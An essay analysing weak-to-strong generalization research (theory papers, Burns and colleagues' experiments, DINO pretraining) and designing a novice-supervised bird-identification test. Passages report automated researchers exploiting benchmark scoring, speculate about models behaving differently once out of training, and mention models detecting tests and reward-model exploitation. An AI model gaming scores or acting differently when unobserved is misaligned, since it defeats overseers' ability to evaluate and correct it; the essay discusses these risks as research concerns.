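*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves something similar for a harder kind of task. In its theory, each model is a direction, represented by a unit vector w in d dimensions, and its answer to input x is f(w·x), where f is a fixed nonlinear function. The true answers come from a direction v\*, and the supervisor's labels come from a different one. The inputs vary more along one direction than along the others. Pretraining finds that direction without labels, and the student starts from there.

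Let r be the student's distance from the truth, ‖w − v\*‖, and let L be its average loss on the supervisor's labels. The key inequality is

⟨∇L(w), w − v\*⟩ ≥ μr² − φr

The left side is positive when a small training step brings the student closer to the truth. On the right, μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student toward the truth, and φ limits how much the supervisor's mistakes can change that pull. The right side is positive as long as r, the student's distance from the truth, is greater than φ/μ. If μ is 0.5 and φ is 0.1, small training steps are guaranteed to bring the student closer until it is 0.2 from the truth, but the inequality doesn't guarantee any progress after that.

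It holds only in a region around the truth, where w·v\* is at least some threshold τ. Worst-case calculations for three choices of f give this region a radius between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees, although simulations suggest it can extend to about 50 degrees. A student that starts in a random direction has almost no chance of being inside this region. With 10,000 dimensions, a typical random start is more than 89 degrees from the truth.

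For a student that starts inside the region, Yao and colleagues prove that after T training steps the average squared distance is at most

k(2 − 2τ) + (1 − k)(7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²), where k = (1 − δμ/d)^T

plus a term that vanishes as d grows. Here δ sets the size of the training steps and G limits how much they vary at random. The weight k starts at 1 and shrinks, so the bound slides from the edge of the region, 2 − 2τ, towards a floor that depends on the random variation and on the supervisor's bias.

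The theorem is weaker evidence for (b) than it may look. Without pretraining, the student in this theory fails even when every label is correct, because Yao and colleagues deliberately chose a task that is very hard to learn from a random start. The student therefore needs pretraining to learn the task, whoever provides the labels.

The floor is also a problem. The supervisor's own direction fits its labels perfectly, so there would be no pull on a student there, and the left side of the inequality would be zero. If the supervisor is inside the region, its squared distance from the truth is therefore at most φ/μ, which is the floor. So the theorem guarantees an improvement only over supervisors outside the region.

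The simulations are more encouraging. With a suitable learning rate, a student that started with a larger error than its supervisor ended with a smaller one. Students trained for too long drifted back towards the supervisor's level of error, as the probe does with the husky judge.

### Pythia and OLMo during pretraining

Yao and colleagues also tested real language models. The students were released checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at many points during pretraining. There were 154 from a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and 317 from an OLMo model with 7 billion. The supervisors were models from the same families with about 1 billion parameters. The task was to predict which of two replies was more helpful or, in a second dataset, more harmless.

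Students from the earliest pretraining checkpoints, including about the first 15 for Pythia, did worse than their supervisors. Students from later checkpoints did better than their supervisors, and performance kept rising with further pretraining for a while before levelling off. The weak labels came from the same supervisor throughout, so the change must have come from pretraining.

Linear probes trained on correct labels helped predict which checkpoints would do well. Over the first 50 Pythia checkpoints, probe accuracy accounted for 90% of the variation in the students' scores on harmlessness and 66% on helpfulness. The usual measure of pretraining progress, how well a model predicts text, accounted for only 26% on harmlessness and 37% on helpfulness. But with OLMo on helpfulness, the two measures did about equally well, at 44% and 45%.

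Some of this correlation is unsurprising, because the paper describes the student as a linear layer on a frozen network, which is almost a linear probe already. The curves also show accuracy instead of PGR. A later checkpoint would probably score higher with correct labels too, so we can't tell from the curves whether pretraining increased the share of the gap that students recovered.

### Three ways to outdo a teacher

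A student can outperform its teacher for reasons unrelated to pretraining. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes three mechanisms, one of which does not depend on what the student has already learned.

**Correcting an overfitted teacher.** Ridge regression fits a model to its labels while penalizing large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best λ for the teacher is the variance of its label noise times the number of features, divided by the number of examples. With a variance of 1, 500 features and 2,000 examples, that is 0.25. A teacher with a smaller λ fits some of the noise, and a student with a suitable λ can remove part of it. If the teacher's λ is 0.25 or more, a student of the same kind can never do better than the teacher. This mechanism is little help to (b), since the teacher's developers could have prevented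 the mistakes by choosing a better λ.

**Starting with better features.** Here the student's training penalizes weights less along one direction, which represents something the student learned in pretraining. Let ζ be the correlation between that direction and the truth. The extra benefit to the student is proportional to ζ², so a direction with a correlation of 0.5 gives a quarter of the benefit of one with a correlation of 1. If ζ is large enough, the student can outperform even a teacher with the best possible penalty.

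**Combining the teacher's knowledge with the student's.** Moniri and Hassani give the example of holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which takes vocabulary (the easy part) and logical reasoning (the hard part). The teacher learns only the easy part. The student already has the hard part from pretraining on other tasks, and after one training step on the teacher's labels, its network represents both. Too much training on those labels could make it forget the hard part.

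This last mechanism is the closest to (b), because the teacher lacks an ability and the student supplies it. But if the student learned to reason from text that people wrote, it got good human answers through its pretraining data, which Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. For example, they think GPT-4's pretraining data very likely contained simple science questions like the ones in their tests.

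### Students that start from nothing

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, obtained the effect without pretraining. They used two-layer networks in which the bottom layer is random and fixed, and only the top layer is trained. The student's bottom layer has many more units than the teacher's. The student outperforms the teacher if its training stops early enough, because it learns the broad pattern in the teacher's labels before it learns the teacher's mistakes.

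The teacher in this theory is as well trained as it can be, so its mistakes come from being too small, which is a real lack of ability. The student has no other teacher and no earlier training. So when a student outperforms its supervisor, we can't assume that it does so because of a pretrained prior. Guo and colleagues' students on CIFAR-100 also started from random weights and recovered more than half the gap, although the teacher may have labelled images whose correct labels it had already seen.

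There is a limit to this kind of improvement. On a scale where a model that always answers zero has a squared error of 1, the student's error is at least three quarters of the square of the teacher's:

| Teacher's error | Lowest possible student error |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0075 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |

A student can therefore remove nearly all the remaining error only if its teacher is good. The same limit applies to pretrained features if the top layer starts from zero. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that a student's error can shrink in proportion to the square of the teacher's when the true pattern is simple enough. With other patterns or stopping times, the improvement can be smaller or disappear.

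Related work suggests that these results aren't limited to one model. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* (2026) finds that weak labels can even change the rate at which a student's error falls. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses how a small convolutional network, the same type of network as AlexNet, learns from an even simpler one.

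*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) shows that, in theory, a student can succeed under some conditions even when its teacher's labels are almost as bad as random guesses. This doesn't contradict the limit, because the paper studies classification, where only the sign of the student's output matters. If the right answers are +1 and −1 and a student gives +0.1 and −0.1, its squared error is 0.81 but it classifies everything correctly. The student's features also fit the task better than the teacher's do, so this result is closer to the ones that rely on pretraining.

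The CIFAR-10 experiment by Szczecina and colleagues, in which 60% of the labels were wrong, gives a rough idea of how much pretraining contributes. The PGR, calculated as before, was 0.45 without pretraining and 0.77 after pretraining on the unlabelled photographs. Pretraining made a large difference, but the network without it still recovered almost half the gap. The label errors in this experiment were random, but pretraining helped less when people had made the errors.

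### What DINO learned without names

To test whether a pretrained prior can make up for a supervisor's lack of ability, we need a student that has learned a lot but hasn't already learned the answers from people. CLIP doesn't qualify because it learned from captions. DINO comes much closer, so the experiment in which AlexNet supervised DINO matters more than its size suggests. Burns and colleagues ran it specifically to avoid pretraining leakage, and the PGR was about 0.5.

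*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes DINO, a method for training a vision network without labels. DINO cuts several large and small pieces out of a photograph and alters them, for example by changing the colours or adding blur. Two copies of the network turn the pieces into lists of numbers. Training adjusts the first copy so that its list for one piece matches the second copy's list for another piece of the same photograph. The second copy is a slowly updated average of the first and receives only the large pieces. Two further adjustments stop the copies from agreeing by giving every picture the same list. The network therefore has to give similar lists to a dog's ear and to the whole dog.

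The resulting features look much like the clumps in the husky example. Caron and colleagues tested this without training a classifier. They compared each new photograph with ImageNet's labelled training photographs and predicted its class by a vote among the 20 with the most similar features. With the larger of the two networks that Burns and colleagues later used, this prediction was right 77.4% of the time, compared with 80.1% for a linear probe. Photographs of the same class were therefore mostly neighbours already, and labels were needed only to name the groups.

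The network had also learned something about outlines. Caron and colleagues compared the parts of a picture that had the most influence inside a smaller DINO network with the true outlines of objects in the VOC segmentation dataset. The overlap was 45.9%, compared with 27.3% for the same type of network trained on ImageNet's labels and 22.0% for one with random weights. Object categories seem to stand out in photographs even without labels.

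### Who chose the photographs

People still had some influence on what DINO learned. The version in the AlexNet experiment learned from ImageNet without the labels, but annotators had already selected the photographs, accepting each one as an example of a particular class.

The selection of images probably helped. When a photograph is mostly of one animal, two large pieces of it usually both show the animal, so matching them teaches the network about animals. Two pieces of an ordinary street scene might show a bus and a tree. Caron and colleagues left it to future work to train on random, uncurated images.

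Pretraining on a different selection of about 1.2 million landmark photographs, again without labels, improved results on a test of finding other pictures of the same Oxford landmark. The score rose from 41.8% with ImageNet pretraining to 51.5%, and from 13.7% to 24.3% on a harder version of the test. The network and the method were the same, so the choice of photographs affects which concepts stand out. People could put together a suitable collection because they know what a landmark is, but they couldn't do so for a concept that no one understands.

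Human labels also influenced DINO's design. Caron and colleagues compared different versions by their accuracy on ImageNet's classes:

| Version of DINO | Accuracy by nearest neighbours |
|---|---|
| Standard | 72.8% |
| Without the small pieces | 67.9% |
| With a different measure of mismatch | 52.6% |
| Second copy identical to the first | 0.1% |

Choices like these convey very little information. Picking the best of 64 designs conveys at most 6 bits, which is far too few to describe what a lynx looks like but can be enough to find a design whose features group photographs the way people do. Without labels, researchers could still have noticed the complete failure in the last row, because the network's output would hardly have varied between pictures, but they would have found it much harder to choose among the first three rows.

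The experiment still has some value, because DINO's training didn't show which photographs belonged together, and the model had to find the groups by itself. Burns and colleagues could fairly say that the experiment greatly reduces pretraining leakage, but they go slightly too far in saying that there is none.

### Concepts that may not stand out

A lynx differs from a house cat in its ears, coat and build, so a network has many ways to tell them apart, but an honest answer and a skilful lie may differ by a single word. A model must represent something about honesty to lie well, but whether an answer is honest may have only a small effect on the model's features, while other properties, such as how confident or polite the answer sounds, have a large one. In the two-feature picture, honesty would then have a small a and politeness a large b. If raters also tend to prefer polite answers, the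 student could learn to be polite instead of honest.

Someone who doubts (b) because honesty may not stand out would still have expected DINO to do well on animals and household objects. The DINO result should reassure people who thought no student could outperform an incapable supervisor, but it does much less to answer doubts about honesty.

Burns and colleagues' reward-modelling results give those doubts some support. The PGR was usually about 10%, far lower than on the other language tasks, and almost never above 20%, even when student and supervisor were fairly close in size. This may be because people's preferences combine many considerations and don't form a clear concept inside the model, but that is only a guess, and Burns and colleagues list the difference between the two kinds of task as an open question.

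However, developers may be able to make a concept stand out more. Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, including good and bad replies, without revealing which ones people had preferred. They then trained it on the weak labels. The extra step raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training. When they also stopped training at the best moment, the PGR reached 30% to 40%, close to the results on other tasks.

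Finding the best moment requires correct answers, so a supervisor in (b) could count on only the first of these gains. The extra text may also have helped in a way that wouldn't carry over, because people or stronger models wrote some of the replies. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a form of leakage and suggest repeating the experiment with replies from weaker models only.

Other results suggest that the low scores don't reflect a fixed limit. Anthropic's automated researchers reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences, although they could check their scores without limit. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, helpfulness and harmlessness became easier to read from a model's features early in pretraining, and students outperformed their supervisors on both. Those models had learned from a lot of human writing, in which people often say what they find helpful or harmful.

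Fine-tuning a model on weak labels can make the right concept easier to find in its features. On a selection of language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained a linear probe on a student's features using correct labels. The probe was 72% accurate before the student was fine-tuned on weak labels and 78% accurate afterward, although many of the student's own answers were still wrong. They propose this fine-tuning as a first stage, followed by a simpler method for finding the right concept. But finding it here required correct labels, which a supervisor in (b) wouldn't have.

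Representing the right concept clearly isn't always enough, either. In Jeon and colleagues' test on tissue samples from a new hospital, the right concept stood out very clearly in DINO's features, but a probe trained on AlexNet's labels barely improved on AlexNet.

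## Designing a vision experiment that would count

The labels for the tissue samples came from AlexNet, a small network, but the supervisors in claim (b) are people. Burns and colleagues used models as supervisors partly because experiments without people are quicker to run. To check whether their results hold for human supervisors, they suggest having third-graders (about eight years old) supervise today's strongest models. A similar check in vision could have novices label pictures that experts can identify.

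This would be a form of sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between the novices' and the experts'. Some vision models are already in that position. In *Saliency-based 3D convolutional neural network for categorising common focal liver lesions*, a model classified 79.6% of liver lesions correctly, compared with 68% for trainee radiologists and 86% for academic radiologists. (With only 113 lesions, the difference between the model and the academic radiologists could be due to chance.) But the trainees only read test scans and did not teach the model.

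*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the usual measure of success in sandwiching, which is how close supervision by non-experts comes to supervision by experts. The non-experts normally get help, such as a chance to question the model, though *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which extra assistance gave human judges no overall advantage. A test of (b) should still leave the help out, so that any improvement comes from what the student does with poor labels.

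### A task that novices get wrong for lack of skill

Bird identification is a good task for this experiment. Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015), in *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, gave crowd workers and experienced birdwatchers the same quizzes. One quiz had 37 possible answers, all sparrows, with example pictures of each. A majority vote of ten crowd workers was still wrong more than 30% of the time. A single birdwatcher was more accurate than the ten workers combined and typically took 8 seconds per picture, compared with 19 for a worker, so haste doesn't explain the workers' errors.

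Some other tasks that seem to need expertise are unsuitable. In *E pluribus unum*, people outlined organs and tumours for radiotherapy. For most structures, the combined outlines of two to five non-experts matched the experts' outlines about as closely as the experts' outlines matched each other, so many of the non-experts' errors must have cancelled out. In *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024), people with an average of 22 months' experience were no better at marking objects in satellite images than people without it. A small pilot study can rule out tasks like these. If ten novices voting together do about as well as an expert, or if novices catch up when they have more time, the researchers should choose another task.

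The novices also have to remain novices. In *Learning rate of students detecting and annotating pediatric wrist fractures* (Nagy, Marterer and colleagues, 2022), students marked fractures on 7,000 X-rays over ten days while specialists regularly discussed their mistakes with them. The students' F1 score, which combines the share of fractures they found with the share of their marks that were right, rose from 0.61 to 0.97. This is a good way to make a dataset, but it would invalidate a test of (b), because the specialists' knowledge would reach the model through the students' labels.

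Ordinary quality control can do the same on a smaller scale. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Noisy Data for Fine-Grained Recognition* (2015), Krause, Sapp and colleagues improved their annotators' dog-breed labels partly by mixing in pictures with known answers and giving immediate feedback. An experiment on (b) should not include such feedback.

Novices should label every picture, even when they are only guessing. When crowd workers filtered the pictures for CUB-200-2011, a standard bird dataset, they threw out an average of 11.6% of the correct pictures of each species. They were most likely to throw out the hardest pictures, which are the ones a test of (b) needs most.

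### An answer key that stays sealed

The correct answers can come from experts or, better, from a source that doesn't depend on their judgment, as in the medical studies that used patients' outcomes. DNA sequencing is another such source, and *FungiTastic* (2024) includes a test set of 5,105 photographs of fungi with sequencing data, covering 725 classes.

Errors in the test labels matter more than errors in the training labels. Ornithologists who checked CUB-200-2011 for Van Horn and colleagues found that about 4.4% of its labels were wrong. If the strong ceiling is 95% accuracy, test labels with that error rate could be nearly as inaccurate as the model they are used to score.

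Someone needs to have the true answers to tell whether a student is more accurate than its supervisor. Li and Cai construct two situations that only the true answers can distinguish, because the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the students' answers are identical in both. In one, a student's squared error is 3 lower than its supervisor's, and in the other it is 1 higher.

But the research team shouldn't be able to consult the key as it works. The automated researchers that reached a PGR of 0.97 found ways to exploit the scoring even without seeing the test labels. Wen and colleagues report that limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was very strict, about ten over hundreds of hours of work. For an experiment on (b), it would be simplest for someone outside the team to hold the key and score the finished students once. The team should write down beforehand what it expects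 and how it will interpret each result.

### A student that hasn't learned the experts' answers

CLIP would be a poor choice of student because it may have been trained on captions by birdwatchers. DINO is much better, but people chose the ImageNet photographs it learned from, which include 59 categories of bird with about 1,300 training photographs each.

Researchers could repeat the pretraining without the bird images. For one of their experiments on dog breeds, Krause and colleagues used a network pretrained on a version of ImageNet with the dogs removed. They also removed near-copies of test pictures from their web images, which would be sensible here too.

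However, a network that has never seen a bird may have features too poor to tell similar species apart. I would prefer to train the network on a large random collection of photographs, in which birds appear only as often as people photograph them. The ceiling will show whether the features are good enough.

### Settings chosen without true labels

The team has to decide how fast the student learns, when training stops and which version to keep. It can base these choices on how well the student agrees with novice labels that were held back from training. Or it can test settings on a different subject, such as butterflies, where it may look at the true answers freely, and then use the same settings for birds.

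On the language tasks that Burns and colleagues used, stopping training when the student best matched held-out weak labels raised PGR by only about 5 points, compared with 15 points from stopping when the student's accuracy on the true labels peaked.

The experiment would no longer test (b) if it used even a few true labels. *Trust Functions* describes a method that uses a small set of true labels to learn when to trust a weak teacher, and gets results close to those of training on ground truth.

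### A control with random errors

The control student is the same network, trained on the same photographs but with different labels. To make these, the person with the key takes the experts' labels and swaps some at random until they are exactly as accurate as the novices'. If the control student does well and the novices' student doesn't, the pattern in the novices' mistakes must be responsible. Burns and colleagues made equal-accuracy comparisons of this kind with language models.

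A second control would help explain such a difference. It would mix up the same species as often as the novices do, but on randomly chosen photographs, like Wei and colleagues' synthetic CIFAR labels. In *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024), people who mislabeled some hard pictures tended to give them the label of the most similar group of pictures. A student that does worse when trained on the novices' labels than on this second set is probably learning which pictures look misleading to people.

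### An invented experiment on birds

The numbers in this example are invented. Novices label 20,000 photographs for training and another 1,000 for testing, with one novice per photograph. They are right 70% of the time, so they make 300 mistakes on the test photographs.

Ten other novices then label the test photographs. In 180 of the 300 cases, most of them choose the same wrong species as the original novice. These shared mistakes probably come from a lack of skill. The other 120 mistakes are scattered, and a student could repeat them only by coincidence because nothing in the picture predicts them.

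A network trained on the experts' labels scores 95%, which is the ceiling. The control student, whose labels have random errors, scores 93%:

PGR = (93 − 70) / (95 − 70) = 0.92

The student that never saw the novices' labels gives the same wrong answer as the novices on 6 of the 300 photographs, or 2%. This is how much overlap to expect from a student that isn't copying them. The table shows three possible results for the student that learned from the novices.

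| Student | Score | PGR | Shared mistakes repeated | Scattered mistakes repeated | All novice mistakes repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors (control) | 93% | 0.92 | 4 of 180 | 2 of 120 | 2% |
| Novice labels: mostly copies | 77% | 0.28 | 171 of 180 | 3 of 120 | 58% |
| Novice labels: copies about half | 84% | 0.56 | 96 of 180 | 4 of 120 | 33% |
| Novice labels: rarely copies | 92% | 0.88 | 14 of 180 | 4 of 120 | 6% |

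The student that mostly copies its supervisors still beats them by 7 points, but nearly all the improvement comes from avoiding their scattered mistakes. The result would therefore count against (b), even though a paper could truthfully report it as weak-to-strong generalization. A defender of (b) couldn't blame the network, because the ceiling shows that its features can separate the species and the control shows that it can learn from labels that are wrong 30% of the time.

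If the student copies about half of the shared mistakes, the researchers should check which ones it avoided. It may have avoided mistakes that six of the ten extra novices made and repeated those that all ten made. The correct name would then have been fairly common in the training labels for similar photographs, so simple averaging could explain much of the success. Avoiding mistakes that all ten novices made would be better evidence for (b).

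The student that rarely copies would be the best vision evidence for (b) so far. Suppose someone gives this result a 40% chance if (b) is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The ratio is 4, so a 30% belief in (b) would rise to 63%. The belief wouldn't go higher because a sceptic could still think bird species stand out unusually well in photographs.

The experiment also has to be fair to (b). A student that has never read the names of birds can learn them only from the novices, so if no novice uses the name "semipalmated plover", the student can't use it, even if it recognises the bird perfectly. The team should therefore decide in advance to count only species that novices sometimes name correctly. It should report separately on the species that novices usually get wrong, since these are the hardest test.

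With 1,000 test photographs, the margin of error on a score of 84% is a little over 2 points, or about 0.09 in PGR. That is small enough to distinguish the three results from one another, but too large to tell the best one from the control. Repeating the experiment with several groups of novices would show whether one group had unusual habits.

### Studies that come close

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a vision experiment that meets all these conditions. The recent weak-to-strong studies in vision use models as supervisors, and each study with human supervisors misses at least one of them.

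Vision experiments often lack the skill gap. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, trained models on crowd workers' labels for CIFAR-10 using 13 different methods. All the models were more accurate than the workers, scoring from 84.5% to 90.0%. The models' mistakes were more like one another's than like the workers', even when the models had learned from different sets of human labels. This is mildly encouraging for (b), but the ten classes are things like cats and trucks, which nearly everyone can recognise in a clear picture.

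*Ossification area localization in pediatric hand radiographs using deep neural networks* is closer in form. A non-expert marked areas of bone growth on 240 X-rays, and a network was trained on these marks. On new X-rays, about 99% of the network's marks matched the non-expert's and about 93% matched an expert's, so the network had apparently picked up some of the non-expert's habits. But the non-expert and the expert agreed almost perfectly by a standard measure, which left only a small skill gap for the network to overcome.

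The gap is larger for satellite maps. *Dynamic World, Near real-time global 10 m land use land cover mapping* describes a global land cover map trained mostly on non-experts' labels. On the validation images, the non-experts agreed with the experts' consensus 77.8% of the time. Their mistakes followed a clear pattern, since about 95% of what they called water was water according to the experts, but only about 41% of what they called shrub was shrub. Because non-experts didn't supply all the training labels, the finished map can't show what a student would learn from their labels alone. Retraining the model on only those labels would come much closer to testing (b).

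Other studies also combine the two kinds of label. *Semantic segmentation dataset authoring with simplified labels* started with one medical annotator. Adding three non-medical annotators improved one model's score by 5.8%, and adding a second medical annotator instead improved it by 9.2%.

The best-known results for birds come from teachers who weren't novices. Krause and colleagues trained a network on pictures from web searches for the names of thousands of bird species. It scored 91.9% on CUB-200-2011, compared with 84.4% for a network trained on that dataset's own labels. The web had far more pictures, and many of the people who posted them presumably knew what they had photographed.

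Van Horn and colleagues found something similar with pictures from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. For 40 species, a classifier trained on all the search results was 78% accurate, the same as one trained on only the pictures that experts approved. Keeping only the pictures that all five novice crowd workers accepted reduced accuracy to 68%, mainly because so few were left. The workers only accepted or rejected names that came from the search.

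Outside vision, the results are mixed. *Factors affecting the labelling accuracy of brain MRI studies* describes a classifier of radiologists' written reports that had an F1 score of 0.90 when trained on a neuroradiologist's labels but only 0.76 when trained on a non-specialist physician's. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on records of human chess games, and it sometimes played better than any player in its data. Playing strength in chess can be checked independently, since each game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. They explain the result by the model's choosing the moves to which it assigns the highest probability. This works much like a vote among the players, so it removes individual mistakes but not those that most players share.

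The full experiment may be easiest to run with fungi. *Improving Fungi Prototype Representations for Few-Shot Classification* (2025) reports that expert mycologists reviewed and labelled the observations used for training, so ceiling labels already exist, as does the test set with DNA data. The main thing missing is labels from novices. DNA may separate some species that look identical in photographs, which would lower the ceiling, but it would also show where the mycologists were wrong.

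### What a clean success would leave untested

No experiment with DINO as the student could reveal whether a model will give the answers its supervisors want during training and then behave differently later, because a bird classifier cannot detect that it is being trained. A language model could learn to behave this way, and its training data may include a great deal about how people train and test such systems. Researchers already have to allow for models that detect when they are being tested. In January 2026, Anthropic announced a new version of Petri, its automated tool for auditing models' behaviour, with more realistic scenarios to make tests harder to detect.

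The bird experiment also tests the student only on ordinary photographs. In RLHF, developers use the learned reward model to train another model, which gets a reward for whatever the reward model rates highly. A reward model that is right about 92% of photographs still makes mistakes that the other model could learn to exploit. Burns and colleagues measured how accurate their reward models were but left training another model with them to future work.

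Researchers could add a small version of this test to the bird experiment. They would train an image generator to produce pictures that the student confidently identifies as a particular species, then ask experts what the pictures show. If the student's confidence kept rising while the pictures looked less and less like that species, its high PGR would be a poor guide to how safely developers could use it as a judge.
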